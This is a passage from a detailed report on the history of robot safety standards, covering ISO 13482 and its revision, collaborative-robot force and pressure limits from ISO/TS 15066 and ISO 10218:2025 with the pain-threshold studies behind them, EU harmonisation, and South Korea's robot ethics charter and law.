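A rough calculation shows why ISO did not rely on stopping alone. If a robot travels at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s², it covers 0.2 m before it starts to brake and another 0.5 m while braking. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, a common assumption in machinery safety, covers 1.9 m in the same 1.2 seconds. The robot therefore has to begin stopping when the person is still 2.6 m away, so it would hardly ever move in a small kitchen. At 0.3 m/s, the distance falls to 0.9 m. A robot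 that adjusts its speed to the distance and speed of people nearby can therefore keep working in rooms that are too small for a robot that only stops.

These functions protect people only if they work when needed. ISO divides each type of robot into high-risk and low-risk versions and recommends a performance level for each safety function. The example robot is high-risk because it has an arm and is neither small nor light. The recommended level is only a guide, and the maker must work out the required level from its own risk assessment. It may go below the recommended level if it documents substantial reasons.

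In the 2019 guide, ISO assumes that the manufacturer is fully responsible for a robot's autonomous actions, including its wrong decisions, because the robot cannot be responsible and a user who follows the instructions should not be. The British Principles had also held that people, not robots, are responsible, but ISO specifically assigns that responsibility to the manufacturer. It justifies the assumption by the low autonomy of robots at the time, which mostly made simple decisions.

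### Verification and the companion reports

ISO distinguishes verification from validation. Verification is objective evidence that the robot meets its specified requirements, while validation is evidence that it meets the requirements of its intended use. A robot could pass every bench test and still fail validation because its intended users cannot reach the stop button. The clause on both takes up less than a page in the 2014 edition.

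ISO later supplied some of the missing detail in two technical reports. It published the guide to application, which includes five worked risk assessments, in March 2019, and a set of test methods, ISO (2020), in February 2020. Until then, makers had worked for six years under a standard that required them to prove safety but had no companion document on how to test for it.

Even the report on tests lets manufacturers choose the tests and their parameters based on their own risk assessments, according to BSI's description of it. Manufacturers may also conclude that other tests are acceptable. Tests labelled "universal" suit all personal care robots, and the rest suit particular types. ISO gives manufacturers this choice because identical robots pose different risks in different homes. The drawback is that certificates for similar robots may be based on different tests.

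The Japanese project devised its own certification scheme, described in slides from the Cabinet Office of Japan. In the first phase, assessors examine how the company manages design and whether the safety concept is sound. In the second, they check quality control at the factory and test the product. A reviewer then checks the findings before the certifier decides, and surveillance continues after certification. The certifier, the Japan Quality Assurance Organization (JQA), had also helped develop the test methods, so it knew the subject very well but was also already familiar with the companies it assessed.

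### The bed that becomes a wheelchair

Panasonic's Resyone is an electric care bed with a section that detaches and becomes a reclining wheelchair. If a person cannot stand, a carer normally has to lift them from the bed into a chair, which is hard on the carer's back and sometimes dangerous for both. With Resyone, the person stays on the detachable section, so the carer does not have to lift them.

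An engineer who checks such a bed against ISO's list soon finds hazards. A hand could get caught when the chair docks with the rest of the bed. The chair could tip over or roll away with someone in it, or the backrest could start to rise while the person is lying across the join. ISO's instruction to consider users' physical condition matters a lot here, because people who need this bed generally cannot pull a hand away or roll clear.

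Safe design deals with some of these hazards. The engineer can close a gap that could crush a finger, or widen it to the 25 mm minimum given in the general standard ISO 13854. A low, wide base makes the chair harder to tip. For the backrest, the obvious protective measure is a sensor that checks whether the two parts have locked together, and a control system that blocks the motor until they have.

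The lock sensor now has to be reliable, which is a matter of functional safety. On the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, a serious injury, rare exposure and no chance of escape lead to performance level d, the same level that DGUV gives for robot arms without a fence. Frequent exposure raises this to level e, the highest. The engineer must then show that the sensor, wiring and controller together fail dangerously no more often than the level allows. Instructions cover the remaining risks, for instance by telling the carer to check that both of the person's arms are on the mattress before docking.

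JQA certified Resyone on 17 February 2014, sixteen days after the standard's official publication date. The Cabinet Office slides give 1 April as the launch date, while the nomination file lists orders as starting in June.

Panasonic's engineers found the standard hard to use, even though the company had taken part in the project that produced it. In *Design and Evaluation of Rise Assisting Bed "Resyone®" based on ISO 13482*, Kume, Tsukada and Kawakami (2015) called it "a conceptual standard" without concrete values. They said that this, along with the difficulty of interpreting the functional safety standard behind it, made it very hard to understand how to design and evaluate a compliant robot. They published their own case as an example for other companies, providing some of the guidance that ISO's companion reports gave several years later.

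### Why there were no numbers

ISO acknowledged in the standard that "no exhaustive and internationally recognized data" on pain or injury limits for collisions existed when it was published. Researchers were then measuring how much force adults tolerate before it hurts, mainly for factory robots, but a limit for a healthy adult worker may be far too high for an 85-year-old woman with brittle bones. ISO wrote that future editions might include figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

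In the meantime, ISO required makers that used numerical values from other sources to validate that those values were appropriate. Under the 2019 guide, makers should keep forces low enough to avoid pain or discomfort when contact is part of the robot's task, but the guide doesn't give a figure for this either. Inventing one would have been worse, because an official but baseless limit would have given makers a reason to stop investigating once their robots were under it.

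The missing numbers make ISO 13482 more like the ethics charters than its length of about 77 pages suggests. "Avoid discomfort" is not much more precise than "respond as appropriate", the phrase in Murphy and Woods's second law. Unlike the charters, though, ISO 13482 requires the maker to choose a value, justify it, test against it and keep the record. A certifier can check each of these steps, and an inspector who thinks the value is wrong can dispute it.

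This arrangement favours companies that already have test data and expert staff. Panasonic had both, as well as a government test centre, and still struggled. ISO gave a related reason for revising the standard. BSI's *Robotics*, a notice of the proposed revision, says the 2014 requirements "did not fully reflect the limits of reality of the robot parts market". Presumably some makers could not buy sensors or controllers as reliable as the standard required, at least not cheaply enough to sell the robots to care homes.

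### What was certified and what was sold

JQA issued the first certificate a year before the standard was published, certifying HAL against the draft. According to the Cabinet Office slides, by some point in 2015 there were six certificates and four companies with products on sale.

| Product | Maker | Use | Certificate | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | Cyberdyne | Wearable suit | 27 February 2013, against the draft | On sale in fiscal 2013 |
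| Resyone | Panasonic | Bed and wheelchair | 17 February 2014 | 1 April 2014 |
| Area management system | Daifuku | Vehicles in distribution centres | 17 February 2014 | Not given |
| HAL for Labor Support | Cyberdyne | Lower-back support for workers | Announced 12 November 2014 | 30 September 2014 |
| HAL for Care Support | Cyberdyne | Lower-back support for carers | Announced 12 November 2014 | Not given |
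| RT.1 | RT Works | Powered walking aid | Date not given | 14 July 2015 |

The fourth company was Honda, which launched its walking aid in July 2015. Seven robots were certified, according to *Project for developing and evaluating efficacy and safety standards of lifestyle support robots*, a web page from AIST, the national research institute that led the work.

Sales were small. The nomination file reports about 60 Resyone beds in total and several hundred life-support robots in care facilities. Cyberdyne's revenue from HAL rose from 280 million yen in fiscal 2013 to 450 million in fiscal 2014, and the file presents certification as a boost to both products. But Cyberdyne also released a new model in 2014, which could account for much of the increase. Even if certification caused all of it, the extra 170 million yen is about 2% of the project's cost. Sony's Aibo had sold far better without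 any such standard, although a toy dog is much cheaper than a motorised bed and far less likely to injure anyone.

The dates also fit poorly with the idea that the certificate opened the market. According to the slides, Cyberdyne launched HAL for Labor Support six weeks before Cyberdyne (2014) announced its certificate, so the certificate cannot have been a condition of sale, at least for that product. Panasonic, however, launched Resyone six weeks after certification, and may well have waited for it. That would fit the Cabinet Office's account of firms that held products back for lack of a standard, which is the best evidence for a real effect.

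The influence of particular clauses is hard to trace because the project's prototypes shaped the draft, which was then used to certify those prototypes. If a feature of Resyone matches a clause, Panasonic's engineers may have added the feature because of the clause, or the clause may have been written because they had already found that they needed the feature. Cyberdyne acknowledged using the project's results, "such as data management necessary for safety design and certification", to obtain its certificates. This is better evidence of a change in how the company documented its design than of a change in the design itself.

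In its first two years, the standard mostly served the programme that had produced it. Every company in the table except RT Works is listed as a project partner. Companies elsewhere used it later, such as Yujin Robot in South Korea, which obtained a certificate for a logistics robot. *Robots that interact with humans*, a 2017 review, covers a range of assistive, personal care and service robots that comply with the standard, and argues that such standards help products gain market acceptance. But a search found no total for all certifying bodies, and no sales figures for comparing certified and uncertified robots.

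Daifuku and Yujin both certified machines for moving goods under ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. A robot that moves goods around people needs much the same sensing and stopping abilities as a personal care robot, and a buyer of a whole fleet is more likely to ask for a certificate than a family is. The demand seems to have been for a safety standard for mobile robots that work among people, and ISO 13482 was the closest one available.

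### The second edition

ISO reviewed the standard in 2020 and confirmed it without changes, but experts began a revision in November 2021, according to DIN, the German standards body. According to BSI's notice, they revised it because the market had barely existed in 2014, so the first committee had little experience of real use. The revision was to draw on what manufacturers had learned from certification.

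ISO's members voted on a draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), between August and November 2024. It replaces "personal care" with "service" in the title and covers both personal and professional use, whether the robot is stationary, mobile or wearable. A delivery robot in an office building now clearly falls within the scope. The draft excludes driverless industrial trucks, as well as cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards.

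ISO also removed the clauses on person carriers, one of the three original types, and states that the draft contains no requirements for transporting people. A company certifying a bed like Resyone under the new edition might therefore have to look elsewhere for requirements on its use as a wheelchair. New clauses cover robots that ride in lifts, as well as cyber security and data privacy, neither of which had a heading in 2014. A separate chapter on wearable robots includes the danger of a machine bending a joint beyond its range of motion.

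For makers, the biggest change may be the draft's 17-page annex on how reliable each safety function must be. The annex is normative, which means that it contains requirements, whereas in 2014 these levels were recommendations. The draft also gives nearly every hazard its own entry on verification and validation, where the first edition had one short clause for everything. Both changes at least partly answer the complaint that Kume and colleagues made in 2015.

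The clause on autonomous decisions has changed much less. In 2019 ISO expected robots to make more complex decisions in future and thought later revisions would probably expand the clause. In the 2024 draft it is still about a page long, as it was ten years earlier. By 2024 companies were preparing humanoid robots for the home, with software that learns from recordings of people doing chores.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, criticised the revision on these grounds in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee argues that people change their behaviour in response to a robot and the robot then responds to the change, so measuring the machine alone can't establish that it is safe. In Lee's view, ISO recognises such hazards but sets no binding criteria, tests or means of enforcement for them. The last point is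 a little unfair, because no ISO standard enforces itself, and the draft does ask for verification of autonomous decisions. But Lee is right that the usual technique of setting limits on use works badly here. Homes normally have children, visitors and pets in them, so a household robot that is safe only on flat floors among healthy adults is not much use.

Lee also asks whose way of walking and whose idea of acceptable risk the standard takes as normal, and notes that the working groups do not systematically include older people, who are often the intended users. The Japanese project had involved manufacturers, test laboratories and a national rehabilitation centre, and including the people receiving care would not have required any new science.

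Japan and ISO have been developing related standards. Japan wrote a national standard in 2019 for organisations that run services with robots, and ISO published an international one in 2023. Japan then revised its standard, JIS Y 1001 (2026), to correspond to ISO's. The revised standard covers how an operator manages safety, which a standard for makers cannot do. ISO is also drafting common safety requirements for service and industrial robots, which were still a working draft in April 2026.

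The second edition was late. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, according to a standards catalogue, and ISO's project page still showed it in the approval phase in June 2026. By then or soon after, the testing company Intertek was advertising a webinar on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026", but this shows only that the industry expected publication that year. As of December 2026, there is no confirmation that ISO has published it. Unless it has, the standard for a household humanoid is still the February 2014 edition, which ISO wrote for robots that made simple decisions.

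## 2006 to 2026: force and speed limits for collaborative robots

ISO 13482 gives no numerical limits for how hard a robot may press on or strike a person. ISO published such limits for factory robots in 2016. In the ten years before that, it had set limits that were too simple and then withdrawn them.

### From one force to a map of the body

The 2006 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, set conditions for people to work next to a running arm. Roboticists usually summarised them as a choice of three limits: a tool speed of 250 mm per second, a power of 80 watts, or a static force of 150 newtons (roughly the weight of a 15 kg suitcase). These limits were easy to check but crude. A person can bear 150 newtons against the thigh but not against the throat. The speed limit was the same whatever the robot's mass, although at 250 mm per second a robot with 100 kg of moving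 mass has twenty times the kinetic energy of one with 5 kg.

The 2006 edition covered only the robot itself. In 2011 ISO revised that part and added a second one for integrators, the companies that assemble whole installations. It also dropped the fixed limits on power and force, so integrators had to choose safe values through the risk assessment, with no figure to start from.

Germany's accident insurers had already started to develop limits. Their research institute, IFA, searched the literature and injury databases for the effects of blows and pressure on the body, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. IFA used the findings to set limits on impact force, clamping force and pressure for each region of a simple body model, and put them in a recommendation first issued in 2009.

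ISO built on this work in ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a technical specification, which is the form ISO uses when a subject is not yet settled enough for a full standard. It lists pressure limits for 29 points on the body and force limits for the larger regions around them.

### Four methods

The 2011 edition and the 2016 specification cover four ways for a person and a robot to share a workspace:

- **Monitored stop.** The robot stops before the person enters. Its motors stay powered while a safety function checks that it does not move, and it carries on when the person has left.
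- **Hand guiding.** The person moves the arm with a handle near the tool. The handle has an enabling switch, and the arm stops if the person lets go or, in a panic, squeezes hard.
- **Speed and separation monitoring.** Sensors track the person, and the robot slows down or stops to keep a minimum distance.
- **Power and force limiting.** The robot may touch the person while it moves, but force and pressure must stay below set limits.

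With a monitored stop, the robot and the person take turns, so the arm can be as strong and sharp as that of a robot behind a fence. Power and force limiting is the only method that allows for an accidental collision with a moving arm and that needs limits for the human body. Matthias Umbreit, who sits on ISO's robotics committee, writes in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that this method has become much more important in recent years.

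### The separation distance

For the third method, the 2016 specification defines a protective separation distance. If the gap between person and robot becomes smaller than this, the robot must stop. The distance is the sum of six terms:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

- $S_h$ is how far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot brakes. If the system does not measure the person's speed, it has to assume 1.6 m/s.
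- $S_r$ is how far the robot travels towards the person before it begins to brake.
- $S_s$ is how far it travels while braking.
- $C$, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects the person.
- $Z_d$ is the possible error in the measured position of the person.
- $Z_r$ is the possible error in the position of the robot.

In one example, an arm's tool is moving towards a worker at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time the worker covers 0.64 m, and the robot covers 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m during it. A laser scanner 25 cm above the floor detects the worker's legs but not an outstretched arm. For a scanner at that height, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the general standard for placing such sensors, sets $C$, the allowance for this undetected reach, at 1.10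 m. Adding 0.10 m for the scanner's error and 0.01 m for the robot's brings the required separation to 2.10 m.

More than half of this distance is needed because the scanner can't detect hands. Halving the robot's speed, with equally hard braking, would only reduce the total to 1.70 m. A sensor that reliably detected hands would cut $C$ to 0.20 m and the total to 1.20 m at full speed. Designers can use the formula to calculate how much floor space a better sensor or better brakes would save.

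### The contact speed

Under power and force limiting the robot may hit someone, and the designer needs to know how fast it can move when it does. ISO's model consists of two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the body part, $m_H$, the other is the robot, $m_R$, and the spring is the flesh and bone at the point of contact, with stiffness $k$. For the robot's mass, the designer takes half the mass of its moving parts, $M$, and adds the payload, $m_L$, which includes the gripper:

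$$m_R = \frac{M}{2} + m_L$$

The two masses combine into a reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of them:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{1/m_H + 1/m_R}$$

When they collide at speed $v$, the energy available to compress the body is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$. A spring that has reached force $F$ has stored $F^2/2k$. If the force may not exceed $F$, the two expressions are equal at the highest permissible speed:

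$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

An arm with 18 kg of moving parts and a gripper and workpiece weighing 3 kg together has an effective mass of 12 kg. The 2016 specification gives the chest a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists the specification's force limit for clamping as 140 N for both chest and hand. The limit is twice as high for a short blow from which the body can recoil, so $F$ is 280 N.

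| | Chest, free to recoil | Hand, free to recoil | Hand, trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force limit, $F$ | 280 N | 280 N | 140 N |
| Stiffness, $k$ | 25,000 N/m | 75,000 N/m | 75,000 N/m |
| Mass of body part, $m_H$ | 40 kg | 0.6 kg | Cannot move |
| Mass of robot, $m_R$ | 12 kg | 12 kg | 12 kg |
| Reduced mass, $\mu$ | 9.2 kg | 0.57 kg | 12 kg |
| Highest speed, $v$ | 0.58 m/s | 1.35 m/s | 0.15 m/s |

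At 0.58 m/s, the collision has an energy of about 1.6 joules and compresses the chest by 11 mm. The hand is three times as stiff as the chest, but the robot is allowed to hit it more than twice as fast because the hand is light and moves away when struck.

That advantage disappears if the hand is lying on a table. The third column is a rough estimate for this case, based on the clamping limit and a trapped hand that cannot move. The permissible speed falls to about a ninth. An integrator who correctly calculates the speed for a free hand, then runs the robot at that speed over a fixture, has made a serious mistake.

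The formula also assumes that the motors stop pushing at the moment of contact, but real controllers don't do this instantly. Half the moving mass is only a rough figure, because an arm is harder to push back in some postures than in others. The result is therefore a starting value that the integrator has to check by measurement. InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a vendor's guide that lists the same stiffness figure for hands, recommends testing the hand first in most installations.

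To take the measurement, a technician lets the robot run into an instrument with a spring and a force sensor. The spring is often stiffer or softer than the body part it represents, so the technician has to convert the reading using factors from DGUV's *Guideline for conversion table cobots*.

The specification limits pressure as well as force, because the same 140 N feels very different from a padded arm and from the corner of a metal bracket. On the back of the non-dominant hand, the pressure limit for clamping is 190 N/cm². When the contact area is smaller than about 0.7 cm² (a square with sides of just under 9 mm), the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit, and the permissible force falls in proportion to the area.

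### One hundred people in Mainz

The pressure limits come from an experiment on people. DGUV commissioned the medical faculty of the University of Mainz to measure how much pressure causes pain, and DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the procedure. The researchers fixed each subject in place, seated or standing, with aids such as vacuum mattresses. A machine pushed a square plunger, 14 mm across with well-rounded edges, against one of 29 points on the body. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second, and the subject pressed a button at the first sensation of pain. Sensors recorded the total force, the depth of the dent and the distribution of pressure under the plunger.

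About 100 people took part in the study. The researchers measured each point on the body three times, which yielded some 9,000 usable pain thresholds, according to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015). The force increased slowly, taking at least ten seconds to reach 50 newtons, so the results apply to slow clamping by a small, rounded object and not to a blow.

The committee still had to pick one limit for each point on the body from 100 people's pain thresholds. It chose the third quartile, the value that a quarter of the thresholds exceed. Because a threshold marks the start of pain, three quarters of the subjects were already in slight pain at the limit. The requirement not to hurt people had become a requirement not to injure them and not to cause most of them more than slight pain. DGUV openly describes strains at this level as unpleasant events, not injuries.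 The committee could have made contact painless for nearly everyone by using the fifth percentile from the same data, but robots would have had to move much more slowly. The experiment could not determine the right percentile, because that depends on how much discomfort an employer may impose.

The other numbers had less evidence to support them. Most of the force limits, and all the information on blows, came from older literature. ISO doubled the clamping limits to get the limits for blows. It treated these values as provisional.

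### Testing the limits

From 2015 to 2019 the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, tested the provisional values with money from the accident insurers. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, reported about 29,000 individual results from 112 people. For clamping, the team used the same kind of apparatus as Mainz. For blows, it built a pendulum, loaded it to about 6 or 16 kg, and swung it against a strapped-down body part, a little faster each time, until the subject said "stop". The team set the pain threshold at the midpoint between the last painless blow and the first painful one. Subjects wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles in advance.

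Doctors barred the team from testing the neck muscle because a blow there can make a person lose consciousness, so the limits for it are estimates. They also had the team start with arms and legs, and allowed most of the tests on the head and chest only after those first tests had confirmed that pain comes well before injury.

The Fraunhofer team used two contact bodies, a small semi-sharp one like the Mainz plunger and a foam-covered disc 30 mm across. At every point tested, people tolerated more force in a short blow than in slow clamping, and more from a large object than from a small one, as the team had expected. The team had also expected manual workers to differ from other people and specifically recruited some, but it found no significant difference.

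The table compares the 2016 force limits with the third quartiles from the later studies. All values are in newtons, and hand values are for the weaker hand.

| Body point | 2016 limit, clamping / blow | Behrens and Pliske, clamping / blow | Han and colleagues, start of pain, clamping | Han and colleagues, most they could bear, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 140 / 280 | 90 / 110 | 50 | 246 |
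| Abdomen | 110 / 220 | 60 / 80 | 37 | 149 |
| Shoulder joint | 210 / 420 | 70 / 110 | 45 | 255 |
| Back of hand | 140 / 280 | 140 / 250 | 96 | 460 |
| Palm | 140 / 280 | 160 / 360 | 84 | 395 |
| Shin | 130 / 260 | 150 / 270 | 94 | 384 |

According to the Fraunhofer measurements, the literature values were about right for the hand and shin but far too high for the trunk. Lowering the limit for a blow to the chest from 280 N to 110 N reduces the highest allowed speed in the worked example from 0.58 to 0.23 m/s. For a free hand, using the Fraunhofer value for the back of the hand reduces the speed only from 1.35 to 1.21 m/s. A robot that complied with the 2016 limits could therefore have struck a worker's chest at more than twice the speed the same rule would have allowed with better data.

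Behrens and Pliske also disputed the Mainz pressures. Their control group of 11 people repeated the Mainz test and felt pain at much lower pressures at most points on the body. The third quartile was 70 N/cm² instead of 260 for the palm, and 40 instead of 140 for the abdomen. The total forces in the two studies were much closer, so the control group was not simply more sensitive. The difference presumably comes from how the two teams measured or processed the pressure.

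At 19 of the 29 points, the Mainz values also imply that people tolerate more pressure in slow clamping than the Fraunhofer team measured for a short blow, when they should tolerate less. The group of eleven people was small, but a South Korean study finished in 2019 produced similar results. Behrens and Pliske strongly recommended replacing the Mainz values in future standards.

Han and colleagues at Kyung Hee University in South Korea argued instead that limits based on the start of pain make robots needlessly slow, and that the maximum bearable pain would be a better criterion. They clamped 40 healthy men in their twenties at 29 points on the body, and recorded the force at which pain started and the force at which the men could bear no more. At nearly every point, the ISO force limit lay between the two. A few of the men had redness or bruising afterwards, but none needed hospital treatment.

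This is a reasonable argument about injury but a poor one about work, because the subjects were young, rested and fed, had agreed to the test and could stop it. Han and colleagues also kept the third-quartile rule but applied it to the maximum bearable pain, so three quarters of these men would have stopped the test before the force reached the proposed limit. Two of the six researchers worked for a company, Safetics. The insurers' own approach allows a middle position, in which the criterion is either the start of pain or the start of injury, such as a small bruise, depending on the risk of a collision. A blow that a worker might suffer once in several years does not need the same limit as one suffered every shift.

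*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a later trial by the same university with the Fraunhofer IFF, casts doubt on the idea that each body part has one correct limit. The researchers swung a pendulum of about 13 kg against the upper arms and thighs of 37 men, who were not strapped down. The men's pain thresholds were below the ISO limits but above the earlier Fraunhofer values, probably in part because the contact surface was larger and the men could recoil. The absence of women may also have raised the values. An edge with a radius of 5 mm hurt at lower forces than a cylinder with a radius of 40 mm. Pain depends on the object, the posture and the person, and a table with one force per body region leaves out most of this variation.

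The effect of these studies on the standard is less clear. DGUV reports that the German results went to the standards committees for the next revision, and says the purpose of the new edition is to include verified limits. It does not say which values the committee accepted. The worked example uses the 2016 figures, but the 2025 edition is the one to use for designing a robot cell now.

Some of the limits were wrong, and integrators relied on them for years. But because a force limit is given in newtons, people can test it with a pendulum and find the error.

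### Safe arm, sharp tool

The easiest way to misuse these limits is to apply them to the arm alone. A manufacturer can have its arm correctly certified for power and force limiting, which means that the arm detects a collision and stops with the required reliability. If the buyer then fits a knife for trimming plastic parts, the arm still stops at the set force, but only after the blade has cut into someone's hand.

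A cutting edge 20 mm long and 0.05 mm wide has an area of 0.01 cm², so a pressure limit of 190 N/cm² would permit a force of 1.9 N. That is about the weight of an apple, and far too little for an ordinary robot arm to detect reliably while it is moving. Even that limit is too high for a blade, because it was measured with a round-edged plunger, which presses on the skin instead of cutting it. Power and force limiting is therefore unsuitable for this application at any speed. The integrator has to cover the blade whenever a person could touch it, or switch to a method that stops the robot before anyone gets close.

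ISO (2025) addresses the misunderstanding by dropping the term "collaborative robot" from the new edition of the standard's second part. Only an application can be collaborative or be validated as collaborative. To show why the load matters, ISO compares a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. The new edition includes separate clauses on the shape and surfaces of tools and on protective devices for them.

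Smaller changes can also invalidate an assessment. Many arms have no sensitive skin and estimate collision force by comparing the torque in their joints with the torque expected from the movement and the load. If a technician enters the wrong payload, the estimate will also be wrong, and ISO has a clause covering this setting. A factory that switches from plastic caps to sheet-metal brackets has changed the contact area, so someone needs to measure again, even though the robot and its certificate have not changed.

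### The 2025 edition

ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025. The second part now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, so the contact limits moved from a technical specification into a full standard. Hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting remain as methods of collaboration. The monitored stop has become a safety function, "monitored-standstill", that any robot application can use.

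The annex on separation distance is normative, so its content is a requirement, but the annex with the contact limits is only informative. The main text does set requirements for power and force limiting and for verifying biomechanical limits. The informative status fits the evidence, since the committee would have struggled to defend each limit as a firm requirement.

Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. The 2011 edition applied the same requirements to every industrial robot, whatever its size, according to IBF Solutions. Class 1 is for very weak robots that can reasonably be judged to pose no significant hazard, and their control functions usually need only performance level b. Class 2 has stricter requirements and covers all other robots, including nearly every industrial robot.

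ISO also largely gave up its blanket rule for functional safety. Under the 2011 edition, all safety-related control functions had to meet performance level d with category 3. The new second part lists almost every conceivable safety function and assigns a default level to each:

| Safety function | Status | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Mandatory | c |
| Protective stop | Mandatory | d |
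| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | Mandatory | d |
| Enabling function | Required under certain conditions | d |

The emergency stop has the lowest level of the four because a person has to press it, usually when something else has already failed, whereas the protective stop works automatically and people rely on it all day. A designer may depart from a default only after a more thorough risk assessment with more paperwork. The list fills a 22-page annex. IBF Solutions calls the annex informative, but ISO's table of contents marks it as normative, which makes it much harder to ignore.

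Another new function is the normal stop, used for example at the end of a shift. The robot must come to rest safely, without dropping what it is holding. One purpose is to keep workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

The standard now also covers cybersecurity, "to the extent that it applies". On a force-limited arm, the limit that protects the worker is set in software, so anyone who can change it over the network can make the robot dangerous without changing its appearance. The design clause on cybersecurity is less than a page long, so it can do little more than refer the integrator to other standards.

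ISO restricts the whole series to industrial workplaces where the public has no access or restricted access and the people near the robot are working adults. A maker of care robots or household humanoids who applies the contact limits is therefore using them outside their scope.

### A harmonised standard for 135 days

ISO/TS 15066 never became a harmonised standard. For more than ten years, an integrator in Europe who kept to its limits had good evidence of careful work but could not claim a presumption of conformity on that basis. This changed on 7 September 2026, when the EU published the references to both new parts in its Official Journal through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026).

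The listing was published 19 months after the standard itself. IBF Solutions reports that an unresolved copyright question for a while left it unclear whether the listing would happen at all. ISO sells its standards, but in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of an organisation, run by the American campaigner Carl Malamud, that wanted free public access to harmonised standards.

The European Commission added the 2025 edition to the list without removing the 2011 one, which has no limits for contact with the body. A company can therefore choose either edition until 20 January 2027. On that day the new machinery regulation replaces the directive, and the Commission's decision repeals the entire list, 135 days after the Commission added the new robot standards to it.

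The standards then need to be on a new list under the regulation. The Commission called the first such list a priority in April 2026, according to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of an EU expert group on machinery, but the list had still not appeared in October. If the robot standards are not on a list by 20 January, integrators who follow them will lose the presumption of conformity again.

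## 2007 to 2026: South Korea's ethics charter and safety certificate in one law

At ISO and in Europe, robot standards and robot ethics documents mostly came from different organisations, which makes their results hard to compare. In South Korea, the industry ministry (its full name has changed several times) wrote both. It issued safety standards for service robots in 2006 and a draft ethics charter in 2007. A 2008 law allowed the government to enact the charter, and in 2023 the legislature added a compulsory safety certificate to the same law. The South Korean case is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of robot regulation offers, although it is only loosely controlled.

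### Seven chapters

Press reports in March 2007 described the charter's authors as a small team that included futurists and a science fiction writer, and expected the finished text within the year. That picture of the authors was incomplete. 주 cites a 2007 paper on enacting the charter from the task force of a robot industry policy forum, so people concerned with building up an industry were working on it too. The timetable was wrong. The ministry did release a text in 2007, but only as a draft. 주 summarises its seven chapters:

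| Chapter | Who has to act | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal | Nobody | Confirm human-centred ethical norms so that people and robots can prosper together |
| 2. Common principles | People and robots | Uphold the dignity of life, and information and engineering ethics, towards each other |
| 3. Human ethics | People | Always judge and decide in a good way when making and using robots |
| 4. Robot ethics | Robots | Obey people as a friend, helper and partner, and do not injure them |
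| 5. Manufacturers' ethics | Makers | Build robots that protect human dignity, recycle robots, protect information |
| 6. Users' ethics | Users | Respect robots as friends; no illegal modification or misuse |
| 7. Implementation | National and local government | Take effective measures to realise the spirit of the charter |

Chapter 4 is close to Asimov's first two laws, but in 주's summary it does not rank them. Under Asimov's ranking, a robot should refuse an order to hurt someone.

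Chapter 2 is stranger, because under it people and robots owe each other respect for the dignity of life. EURON's contributors had set such questions aside as premature a year earlier. Chapter 6 also conflicts with the British Principles of 2011, whose drafters thought of robots as products and worried about toys that exploit their owners' attachment. A company that taught customers to respect a robot as a friend would follow the Korean draft but might break the British rule on deception.

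The most practical duties are in chapter 5. An engineer can design a casing that comes apart for recycling, and a company can encrypt the data its robots record. But as 주 describes them, neither duty includes a way to measure compliance, so a maker could recycle only the packaging and claim to comply.

### The ministry's other documents

By 2009 South Korea had 13 national standards for service robots, seven of them about safety, and about 50 industry standards besides. The safety standard for automatic charging exists because a robot that moves by itself can drive into a source of heat, and its battery can then catch fire or explode. (One of the six standards that are not about safety covers how a robot expresses emotion, so the committees were willing to try softer subjects.)

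In 2010 the ministry's standards agency matched Asimov's laws with engineering measures, as 주 reports. For the first law, it listed collision avoidance, safe speeds, bodies without sharp edges or gaps that trap a finger, and protection against electric shock. For the second, it listed an emergency stop that takes priority and controls that are easy to use. For the third, it listed enough strength to survive a fall and security against unauthorised users. The ministry had written "do not injure people" into chapter 4 of the draft charter without listing any such measures.

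It is much less clear that these standards changed any robot. 주 does not name a product built to them, and the robot law did not require anyone to follow them. In 주's view, the planned charter was the only part of the law and its two implementing regulations that dealt directly with safety, and it had little force. 주 also complained that the standards covered mechanical and electrical hazards but did little about malfunctions or deliberate harm. The complaint about malfunctions is only half right, because the 2006 standards include risk assessment, the step in which a designer would look for possible malfunctions.

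### "May enact and promulgate"

The *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) is mainly meant to build up the robot industry. It provides for five-year plans, investment companies and "robotlands", which are sites with robot exhibition halls. The ethics charter is in the chapter on distributing robots, just before an article on public relations.

Article 2 defines the charter as a code of conduct for persons who develop, make or use robots, so a chapter of duties for robots had no obvious place in it. Under Article 18, the government "may enact and promulgate" the charter. Under other provisions, the government "shall" prepare measures to spread the charter, and every five-year plan must include matters concerning its practice. The government therefore has to plan for putting the charter into practice, even though it does not have to write one. Article 18 sets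 no deadline for enacting the charter and no penalty for breaking it.

Under the implementing decree, any charter had to cover the ethical direction of robot technology, and values and guidelines for making and using robots. The minister had to consult other ministries and robot organisations first, and publish the charter without delay.

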